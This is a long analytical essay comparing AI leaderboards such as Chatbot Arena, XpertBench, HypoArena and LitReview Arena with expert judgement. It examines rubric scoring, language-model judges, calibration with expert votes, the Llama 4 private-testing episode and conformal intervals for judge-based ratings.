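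Gemini models may do better on Arena than on XpertBench because voters like their writing style more than the rubrics reward it. XpertBench's design could also be responsible. Its judge was a Gemini model, but any bias towards its own family would have raised Google's scores, so self-preference cannot explain why they are low. However, the worked examples all came from GPT-5, which might have made the judge more likely to credit good points that another OpenAI model expressed in a similar way. ByteDance also has a conflict of interest, because it wrote XpertBench and its own model, Doubao, came third on it, compared with 18th on Arena. Leaving Doubao out only raises tau to 0.50, so this conflict has little effect on the overall comparison.

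The XpertBench scores are also uncertain. If a model's score varies by about 25 points from task to task, its average over 245 tasks has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so any of the top three could be the best. ByteDance reports the scores of the seven oldest models to one decimal place and the others to two, so it may have graded the models in two rounds.

Arena's overall ranking agreed even less with expert scores in single fields. Tau between the nine models' Arena ranks and their XpertBench scores was 0.33 in the humanities, 0.28 in both finance and engineering, 0.22 in law and 0.17 in education. None of these differs significantly from zero, and scores for one field are noisier because they rest on fewer tasks. Still, a model's scores can differ widely between fields. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance, over ten points more than any other model, but 42.8% in engineering, where four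 others scored higher. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 58.0% in law, ahead of every Gemini model, although it was outside Arena's top 40.

Arena's Expert leaderboard, which counts only demanding prompts, might match XpertBench better than the general leaderboard does. But Arena's Expert ratings of 5 November 2025 predate seven of the nine models. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are in the same order on both leaderboards and XpertBench, so they provide very little evidence about which leaderboard matches better. Arena's published leaderboard history could supply Expert ratings from April 2026 for a proper test.

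### The same pattern in two other benchmarks

Seven months later, AgenticFinBench and Arena also ranked Google's newer models differently. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was second on Arena's text leaderboard and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth. In AgenticFinBench they came ninth and tenth out of 18 entries, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. Arena's top 15 contained no model from OpenAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot, the makers of those five models.

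Each entry in AgenticFinBench is a model combined with a program that gives it tools, such as search and access to financial data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored from 71.3 to 88.8 depending on the program it ran in, so Gemini's lower score may be partly due to Google's own program. Claude's result is a little more reliable, because Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol both ran in the same program, Pi, where they scored 84.9 and 88.6. Voters in a text arena judge answers to chat messages, so their votes don't test the kind of system a financial analyst would buy, which looks things up.

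AgenticFinBench gives some support to XpertBench's low ranking of Google's models, but the two benchmarks may share a bias. About 61% of XpertBench's contributors came from leading Chinese universities and research institutions, and most of AgenticFinBench's questions are in Chinese. Google's models might do worse on Chinese professional tasks than on American ones, and Arena's voters are yet another population. A first check would be to compare scores on AgenticFinBench's 41 English questions with scores on its Chinese ones.

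GDPval allows only a rough comparison with Arena. Its graders rated Claude Opus 4.1 highest of seven models, judging its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Arena's November 2026 leaderboard also ranks Opus 4.1 above the other six, though only slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would put the same model first one time in seven by chance.

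### Rubric scores and experts' preferences

A mismatch between rubric scores and Arena ratings would be weak evidence against Arena if experts' preferences often contradicted the rubric. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they did by showing pairs of answers to financial experts, who did not know which systems had written them or how they had scored. Two experts judged each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. On randomly chosen pairs, the experts preferred the answer with the higher final benchmark score 73.3% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

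This does not show that the score is a better judge than an expert, because up to three people had settled the verdict it was compared with. Under the independent-error model, and ignoring ties, experts who agree with each other 71% of the time each match the consensus about 82% of the time. A verdict settled by three of them would match the consensus about 92% of the time. One more expert should then agree with that verdict in about 77% of pairs, slightly more often than the score did.

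The other benchmarks have similar results. For XpertBench, Liu and colleagues report that their judge agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it contradicted them, which would be 76% agreement if there were no ties. OpenAI trained a model to imitate GDPval's graders, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, five points less than they agreed with each other. In Chatbot Arena's own check, users agreed with experts about as often as these automated judges did, or more often. Those battles were lopsided, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that an automated score matches experts' preferences better than a crowd does.

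### Errors that a rubric does not cover

In one AgenticFinBench task, Kimi K3 analysed the toy company Pop Mart and reported that its shares had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, although the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%. Someone writing a rubric in advance could require a discussion of the share price but could not list every false number a model might produce.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split each answer into factual claims, had a language model check them against the system's own research and outside sources, and deducted points for errors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in Pi, had ranked first on the rubric alone. It lost 7.6 points and fell to fourth because 41.7% of its answers contained at least one claim that its research didn't support and outside evidence contradicted. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex program, lost only 0.3 points and rose from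 fifth to first.

The experts mostly agreed with these corrections. When fact-checking reversed the order of two answers, they sided with the corrected score in 66.1% of pairs and with the rubric alone in 19.9%. Across random pairs, the correction raised agreement with the experts from 67.8% to 73.3%. Like lay voters, a leaderboard based only on rubrics can therefore reward an answer that covers all the expected points but gets some of them wrong.

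How a rubric combines its criteria also matters. XpertBench has about 17 criteria per task. If they all had equal weight, an answer that failed one would lose about six points, even if the failure made the rest of the advice useless. AgenticFinBench deducts 25 points for an error that reverses the main conclusion and caps the answer's score at 60. This penalty seems closer to how a senior colleague would react to a report recommending the wrong company.

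Rubrics can also give too little weight to presentation. Only 3% of ProfBench's criteria concern style. On GDPval, where professionals judged the work as a whole, GPT-5 lost to the human expert mainly because of formatting errors, and Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work carefully, including how the pages looked. The new instructions removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The professionals were right to mark the squares down, since a client would notice them, but a rubric about the reasoning might not have covered them.

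XpertBench's reviewers also discarded tasks whose grading depended on subjective preference, which made the remaining ones easier to mark consistently. The selection therefore leaves out professional judgements for which there may be no objective criterion, such as how aggressive a lawyer's letter should be or how much help a teacher should give. Pairwise votes by professionals can capture these judgements and may be the better measure on such tasks.

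### Private testing and the Llama 4 episode

Developers can raise an arena rating by tuning a model to please voters, even if the tuning does not make it better at professional work. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies tested many private variants of their models on Chatbot Arena and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. LMArena replied that all developers were welcome to submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair to a company if that company chose to test fewer. It also said that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use.

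Testing many variants helps a developer partly through luck. A model with about 4,000 votes has a margin of error of ±10 points on Arena. If 27 equally good variants each had that many votes, the top one would be rated about ten points too high. LMArena can largely prevent this advantage by rating the released model on new votes.

The second effect of private testing is that it selects for voters' tastes, and new votes do not remove this effect. Suppose the variants' true ratings also differ, typically by ten points from their average. The variant with the best result would then have a true rating about 18 points above the average. Voters do prefer it, so its rating correctly measures their preferences. But if they prefer it for its friendlier tone, a clinician's rubric score would stay the same, and the two rankings would agree less. If they prefer it because it makes fewer mistakes, both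 scores would rise. Whether private testing misleads professional buyers therefore depends on what the developer changed between variants.

According to MUFG's historical ranking, "Llama 4 Maverick Experimental" was second on Arena in April 2025. Meta released a different version as Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast that the released version "actually has no tuning for that at all" and so ranked lower (quoted in Willison, 2025).

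On 22 November 2026, the released Maverick ranked 260th of 427 models on Arena. Newer models explain part of the drop from the experimental version's rank, but the released Maverick was also well below Grok 3, a model of similar age. Grok 3 ranked 158th, though it had been two places below the experimental version in April 2025. In ratings from November 2026, Grok 3 had 1411 points and the released Maverick had 1327. With that 84-point gap, voters would be expected to choose the released Maverick over Grok 3 only 38% of the time. Arena has changed its rating method since April 2025, including how it adjusts for style, so the gap is only a rough measure of the tuning's effect.

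The episode is weak evidence about the voters' judgement, because Meta gave them a different model from the one it released. They rated the released version low once they could try it. A company that chose Llama 4 because of its second place was misled by the name, and expert voters would not have prevented that.

Names can mislead even when a developer labels its versions openly. In April 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.2 ranked eighth on Arena, and the version with high reasoning effort ranked 40th. XpertBench tested the high-effort version. Mistakenly pairing its XpertBench score with the chat version's Arena rank would raise the tau between XpertBench and Arena from 0.44 to 0.56, just enough to be statistically significant.

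## Arenas judged by language models compared with expert judgement

Experts are too scarce to decide every battle in a professional arena, so many arenas use a language model as the judge and check its results against a small sample of expert votes. How well the ratings match expert judgement depends on the judge, and the expert sample is often too small to measure the match reliably, even though the ratings can look as precise as those of a public leaderboard.

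### How a model-judged arena works

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoArena, a July 2026 arena that tests how well models form hypotheses before the answer is known. Its 988 cases come from research papers, company filings, US accident reports and accounts of IT failures. GPT-5.4 rewrote each source without its conclusions, and the competing models must propose explanations worth investigating. In an accident case, a model sees the timeline, the equipment and the instrument readings, but not the probable cause the investigators found.

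In each HypoArena battle, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro reads the case and two models' hypotheses. It gives one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and model A scores 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points accordingly. It then judges the same hypotheses in the opposite order, and HypoArena averages the two scores. If a judge always slightly preferred the first answer, A would score 0.75 and then 0.25, so the battle would end in a tie.

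The order in which two entries are shown affects some model judges more than others. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order in 500 battles from Ideation Arena, Qwen3-Max gave the same verdict on overall quality 92.5% of the time and GPT-4o only 45.0%.

HypoArena fits its ratings with Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a tie as a third outcome instead of half a win for each side. If models A and B have strengths π_A and π_B (the exponentials of the ξ used earlier), then

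P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + θ√(π_A π_B)),

P(tie) = θ√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + θ√(π_A π_B)).

The number θ measures how readily the judge calls ties. With θ = 0.5, equally rated models tie 20% of the time, and models 400 points apart tie 13% of the time.

Fifteen models and a reference answer derived from the original document make 120 pairs. Judging every pair on all 988 cases in both orders would take 237,120 verdicts, which is feasible for a language model. An expert would need about 15 minutes just to read the case and the two answers in a typical battle, or about 30,000 hours to read every battle once. Experts therefore judge a sample, and the researchers compare the experts' ranking with that of the language model judge.

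### HypoArena's check against experts

HypoArena compared its language-model judge with experts on a sample of 1,500 pairwise judgements in finance, social science and biomedicine. Two or three experts covered each field, all practising professionals or senior doctoral students. They used the same rubric as the judge and picked the better answer or called a tie. Across all three fields, the experts' and the judge's rankings of 16 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.90. Tau was 0.97 in finance and 0.85 in social science, but only 0.53 in biomedicine.

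In their main text, Zhong and colleagues attribute the low figure to "interdisciplinary noise", but they note in an appendix that their analysis does not isolate a cause. The explanation is plausible, since two or three people are unlikely to be specialists in everything from cell biology to neuroscience. If it is correct, biomedical experts should also disagree with each other more than financial experts do. The paper doesn't report how often two experts agreed in any field, so this remains untested.

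Sample size probably explains part of the difference. The experts' biomedical win rates include 90.9%, 70.6% and 5.9%, which match 10 wins out of 11, 12 out of 17 and 1 out of 17. This suggests about a dozen battles per model, or around 100 in total. The other two fields seem to have had two to four times as many. With a dozen battles, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Six of the biomedical models had expert win rates between 30% and 44%, too close to rank reliably, and the judge placed those six between fifth and fourteenth.

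A rough calculation suggests that sample size could account for about half of the gap in tau between biomedicine (0.53) and finance (0.97). If the judge agreed with the experts in 75% of battles in both fields, tau would be about 0.6 in biomedicine, with a dozen battles per model, and about 0.8 in finance, with three times as many. The rest of the gap could be due to chance, less consistent experts or a judge that is weaker in biology.

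A more serious problem with the high figure for finance is that the judge's ranking on the sample of battles it shared with the experts differs considerably from its published leaderboard. The experts gave DeepSeek V4 Pro no wins in its finance battles, and the judge also ranked it last on that sample. On the published finance leaderboard, the judge ranked it sixth of the 15 models that appear in both rankings. The tau between the judge's two finance rankings is only 0.50. A model with a middling record is unlikely to win no battles by chance, so the check may have used different answers or settings from the leaderboard.

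The table compares the experts' ranking with the judge's ranking of the sample, the published arena ratings, and the rubric scores the same judge gave each answer. The last two columns cover the 15 models in both rankings.

| | Tau with the judge on the sample | Tau with the arena ratings | Tau with the rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Social science | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
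| Biomedicine | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

In finance and social science, the judge's verdicts on the sampled battles closely matched the experts', but the overall leaderboard agrees only moderately with the experts in all three fields. Agreement is stronger at the top: the experts placed the three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in their top five in every field.

The experts' votes also bear on why XpertBench ranked Google's models lower than Arena did. In April 2026, Arena ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro above GPT-5.4, but HypoArena's experts ranked GPT-5.4 higher in all three fields. In finance, GPT-5.4 won 88.5% of its battles and Gemini won 23.5%. Unlike XpertBench's scores, these votes came from people, who didn't know which model had written which answer. However, GPT-5.4 prepared the cases, so they might have suited its own way of reasoning.

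### Battles and rubric scores

Zhong and colleagues prefer battles to rubric scores because battles separate the models more clearly. Within each field, the arena ratings spanned 345 to 490 points, while the average rubric scores differed by less than one point on a scale from 1 to 5. In the scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the rubric scores were 4 or higher. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a judge will more readily pick the better of two answers than give either a low score.

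They describe the rubric scores as 430 to 725 times more compressed, but this ratio compares scales with arbitrary units. A narrow range can still separate models if the averages are precise enough. If a model's scores typically varied by 0.4 from case to case, its average in each field would have a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. The best and worst models would then be many standard errors apart, although models next to each other in the ranking would often be too close to tell apart.

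A wide spread also doesn't show that the order is right. The rubric scores agreed with the experts' ranking slightly better than the arena ratings did in all three fields. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the experts may have judged different answers, so the comparison doesn't show that rubrics are better, but it doesn't support the preference for battles either.

The choice between rubric scoring and battles matters most for the rank of the reference answers. When Zhong and colleagues ranked 31 entries, including models with access to a library of analytical techniques, the reference answers came first on the rubric and eighth in battles. The experts' ranking did not include them, so the experts' votes cannot show which position is more accurate.

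Changing the judge had less effect. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro agreed with Seed 2.0 Pro in only 66.3% of battles, but the two judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92. Many disagreements on single battles cancelled out in the ratings, as they did among Ideation Arena's researchers. This correlation makes it unlikely that the leaderboard reflects the preferences of just one judge, but both judges could share a preference that experts do not have.

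### Agreement on single battles

Three arenas for researchers have tested language-model judges against their experts' votes. SciArena-Eval contains 2,000 battles, 500 from each of four disciplines, and leaves out ties. Ideation Arena-Eval contains more than 6,000 battles and gives the judge half credit whenever the expert called a tie. LitReview Arena's test used 500 battles and gave half credit for ties and for "both bad".

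| | SciArena-Eval | Ideation Arena-Eval | LitReview Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | o3, best of those tested | Gemini 3 Pro, best of those tested | Qwen3-235B |
| Judge agrees with expert | 65.1% | 72.56% | 60.6% |
| Expert agrees with expert | 82% | 56.8%, or about 70% without ties | 86.1% |
| Judge's estimated match with the experts' consensus | 69% | 90% | 62% |
| One expert's estimated match with the consensus | 90% | 81% | 92% |

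The estimates in the last two rows assume independent errors and are only approximate, because the arenas treat ties differently. But they show that the best judges' scores are further apart than they look. On SciArena, o3 (65.1%) did much worse than a second researcher would have. On Ideation Arena, Gemini 3 Pro (72.56%) agreed with the experts at least as often as they agreed with one another.

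On Ideation Arena, Gemini 3 Pro has about 75% agreement with experts once the half credit for experts' ties is removed, compared with about 70% between two experts. Chen and colleagues conclude that current judges cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences. This is true of single battles, but another expert could not reliably reproduce those preferences either.

The estimate of 90% is probably too high, because the judges and experts may share a bias towards longer proposals. In battles between closely rated systems, the judges chose the longer proposal 58.9% of the time and the experts 55.8%. The benchmark's labels may also be less noisy than one expert's vote if they combine several votes on the same battle.

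Language model judges did worst on feasibility, which covers whether an experiment could work with existing data and hardware. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with experts 64.56% of the time, and only two of the other 13 judges exceeded 60%. Experts' agreement with each other was three points lower on feasibility than on overall quality, while Gemini's agreement with them was eight points lower. A proposal can describe a convincing method that depends on data nobody has, and a researcher who has tried to collect such data is more likely to notice.

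The gap between 65.1% and 82% on SciArena is too large to attribute to sampling error. Each judge saw only the question and the two answers, so it would have had to recognise a misused citation without seeing the cited paper. Zhao and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering usually judged better than similar models that do not. However, DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3 by only 0.7 points, and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 by 2.9.

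These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. Researchers could rerun both benchmarks cheaply because the expert votes are already public. They would need to exclude battles in which the judge is also a competitor, or at least report them separately. On SciArena, o3 was both the best judge and the top-ranked model, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether it favoured its own answers.

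### Calibrating a judge with expert votes

LitReview Arena provides the clearest case of model judges sharing a preference that experts lack. Two judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3.2, agreed with each other on overall usefulness in 74.7% of battles, while experts agreed with each other in 86.1%. If each group's errors were independent, Qwen should have agreed with an expert about 80% of the time, but it did so only 60.6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judges reward fluency and polish.

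Qwen's ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.467 with the experts', according to the paper. The published ratings give about 0.64, possibly because the paper's figure comes from different battles. Almost all of the disagreement in those ratings is over the human-written reviews, which the experts ranked first of ten and Qwen ranked eighth. For the nine AI systems alone, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.97.

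The uncalibrated judge was therefore a poor guide to whether AI systems write better reviews than people, but it ranked the nine AI systems closely enough to the experts that a research group would have made much the same choice from either ranking. The experts' ratings of those systems ranged widely, from 400 to 1449, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge could rank closely matched systems.

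To improve the judge, Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge, which gives Qwen examples of expert decisions before each battle without changing the model. These include up to three examples with a similar structure to the reviews in the new battle and up to three on a similar topic. LitJudge also supplies suggestions for future research from human-written reviews. The correlation with the experts' ranking rose from 0.467 to about 0.78. Adding the same number of random examples raised it only to 0.634, so the choice of examples seems to matter.

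These correlations are imprecise because they involve only ten competitors. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.78 runs from 0.3 to 0.95. Just moving the human reviews from eighth to sixth in the published ratings, with the other nine competitors in the same order, would raise the correlation from 0.64 to 0.78.

This could mean that Qwen learned to recognise and favour human writing rather than to judge reviews better. LitJudge takes its model suggestions only from human drafts, and its expert examples often show human drafts winning. Zhao and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to held-out subfields, but a general preference for human drafts would carry over too. They could test for such a preference by calculating the correlation for the AI systems alone, before and after calibration.

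Using a better judge improves agreement with the experts about as much as calibration did for Qwen. Without expert examples, GPT-5.4's ranking had a correlation of 0.770 with the experts' ranking, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.809. With LitJudge's examples, they reached 0.952 and 0.976. Calibration raised Llama 4 Maverick's correlation only from 0.636 to 0.673. Anyone setting up a similar arena should probably start with the strongest available judge and use the experts' time to check it.

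Calibration also trains the judge to reproduce its experts' preferences. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a judge could reward fashionable topics and familiar styles over unusual but valuable work.

### Whether judges side with lay people

An arena that replaces its crowd with a language model could still misjudge professional work if the model shares lay people's preferences. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested this in dietetics and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions in each field, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered them. Ten registered dietitians judged the pairs of answers in dietetics, and ten clinical psychologists judged those in mental health. GPT-4 and ten lay people for each field judged the same pairs.

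| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agrees with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 agrees with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists agree with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, agrees with lay people | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, agrees with specialists | 68% | 64% |

In both fields, GPT-4 agreed more often with lay people than with specialists. Telling it to act as a dietitian or psychologist moved it towards the specialists and away from lay people, but only by four points. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agrees more with lay people because developers mostly tune their models on lay people's preferences, but they did not test this explanation.

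The evidence is weaker than the reported p < 0.0001 suggests. GPT-4's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each group's judgements were combined into one verdict on each of the 25 questions per field. GPT-4 would then have matched lay people on 20 questions in each field, dietitians on 16 and psychologists on 15. Comparing its agreement with lay people and with experts across all 50 questions, treated as separate observations, gives a p-value of about 0.05. The two competitors also differed in strength, and if GPT-4 and the lay people simply preferred GPT-4o most of the time, they would often agree without noticing the same things about the answers.

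In their written explanations, the specialists pointed out problems that GPT-4 often overlooked. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer failed to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the specialists worried that too much information would confuse or frighten a client.

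A language model judge sometimes agrees with experts rather than lay people. In Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, GPT-4, like the experts but unlike the crowd, preferred short correct answers to long ones with major errors. GPT-4 had written most of those errors itself, and they concerned general knowledge. A judge may agree with experts when it has the relevant factual knowledge, and with lay people when a good answer depends on professional experience. If so, newer judges should agree with experts more often as their knowledge improves.

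*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) compared lawyers' and a language model's assessments of legal advice in Bangladesh. The lawyers considered GPT-4.1 Mini significantly better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek R1, while the language model judging them found no difference. The four models had answered 250 questions from a Facebook group where people ask for legal help. Three licensed lawyers with at least five years' experience and the judging model assessed the answers on criteria such as accuracy and legal appropriateness.

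The judge may have missed errors that the lawyers recognised. Aftahee and colleagues found well-structured answers that contained invented case citations and incorrect procedures, which are hard to spot without knowing Bangladeshi law. The scoring method could also have hidden a difference that the judge detected. The judge marked each answer separately instead of comparing it with another, and if a judge gives nearly every answer high marks, as HypoArena's did, the models' scores will differ little. Having the same judge compare the answers in pairs would help to show which explanation is right.

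Neither study used a current language model as the judge, and the Bangladeshi study had no lay group. The newer tests on HypoArena, Ideation Arena and LitReview Arena have no lay voters either, so they show how often a judge agrees with experts but not whether it agrees more with lay people. In finance, HypoArena's judge ranked the sampled models almost exactly as the experts did. That would be surprising if language models always favoured what lay people prefer, although lay people might have produced the same ranking.

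### Reproducing crowd ratings

Language models can also stand in for crowd voters rather than experts. JudgeArena, released in August 2026, reproduces crowd ratings with a mean error of 54 Elo points. The error is much easier to measure here than in a professional field because so many human ratings are available for comparison. An error of that size would matter little when comparing a leading model with one from several years ago, but it is too large for choosing among the leading models, whose ratings are much closer together.

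A single rating can also be off by much more than the mean error. If the errors follow a bell curve and average 54 points in size, about one model in twenty will be off by more than 130. The usual bootstrap interval would not reveal such errors, because with a million verdicts from the same judge it would be tiny even if that judge consistently overrated models with a certain style.

Conformal Elo estimation, a method from June 2026, addresses this problem by putting intervals on judge-based ratings that reflect the judge's actual errors. It belongs to a family of techniques known as conformal prediction, which in its simplest form works as follows:

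1. Take a set of models that already have ratings from human votes, and have the judge rate them too.
2. For each model, record the size of the difference between the two ratings, and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. For n models and a 95% interval, find the error in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Give a new model the judge's rating plus or minus that error.

With 39 models, the calculation uses the 38th smallest error, which is the second largest. If the new model resembles the others, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 38th. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the judge is biased, although the intervals are wide when the judge is poor.

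The guarantee depends on the new model being similar to those used to measure the judge's errors. A judge tested on last year's models may make larger errors on a new model whose answers are in an unfamiliar style or draw on knowledge the judge lacks. The 95% figure is also an average over many models and sets of past ratings, so the interval could be too narrow for one developer's models and too wide for another's.

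An interval based on crowd ratings shows how far the judge's ratings may be from the crowd's, which could differ greatly from those of clinicians or lawyers. An interval for experts' ratings requires models that experts have already rated, and a simple 95% interval requires at least 19 such models. SciArena has 38 models with at least 100 votes each, so it could provide these intervals for questions about the scientific literature. MedArena's twelve models would support at most a 92% interval, and the largest errors would partly reflect how few votes clinicians cast. A hospital comparing two strong models would probably find that their intervals overlap.
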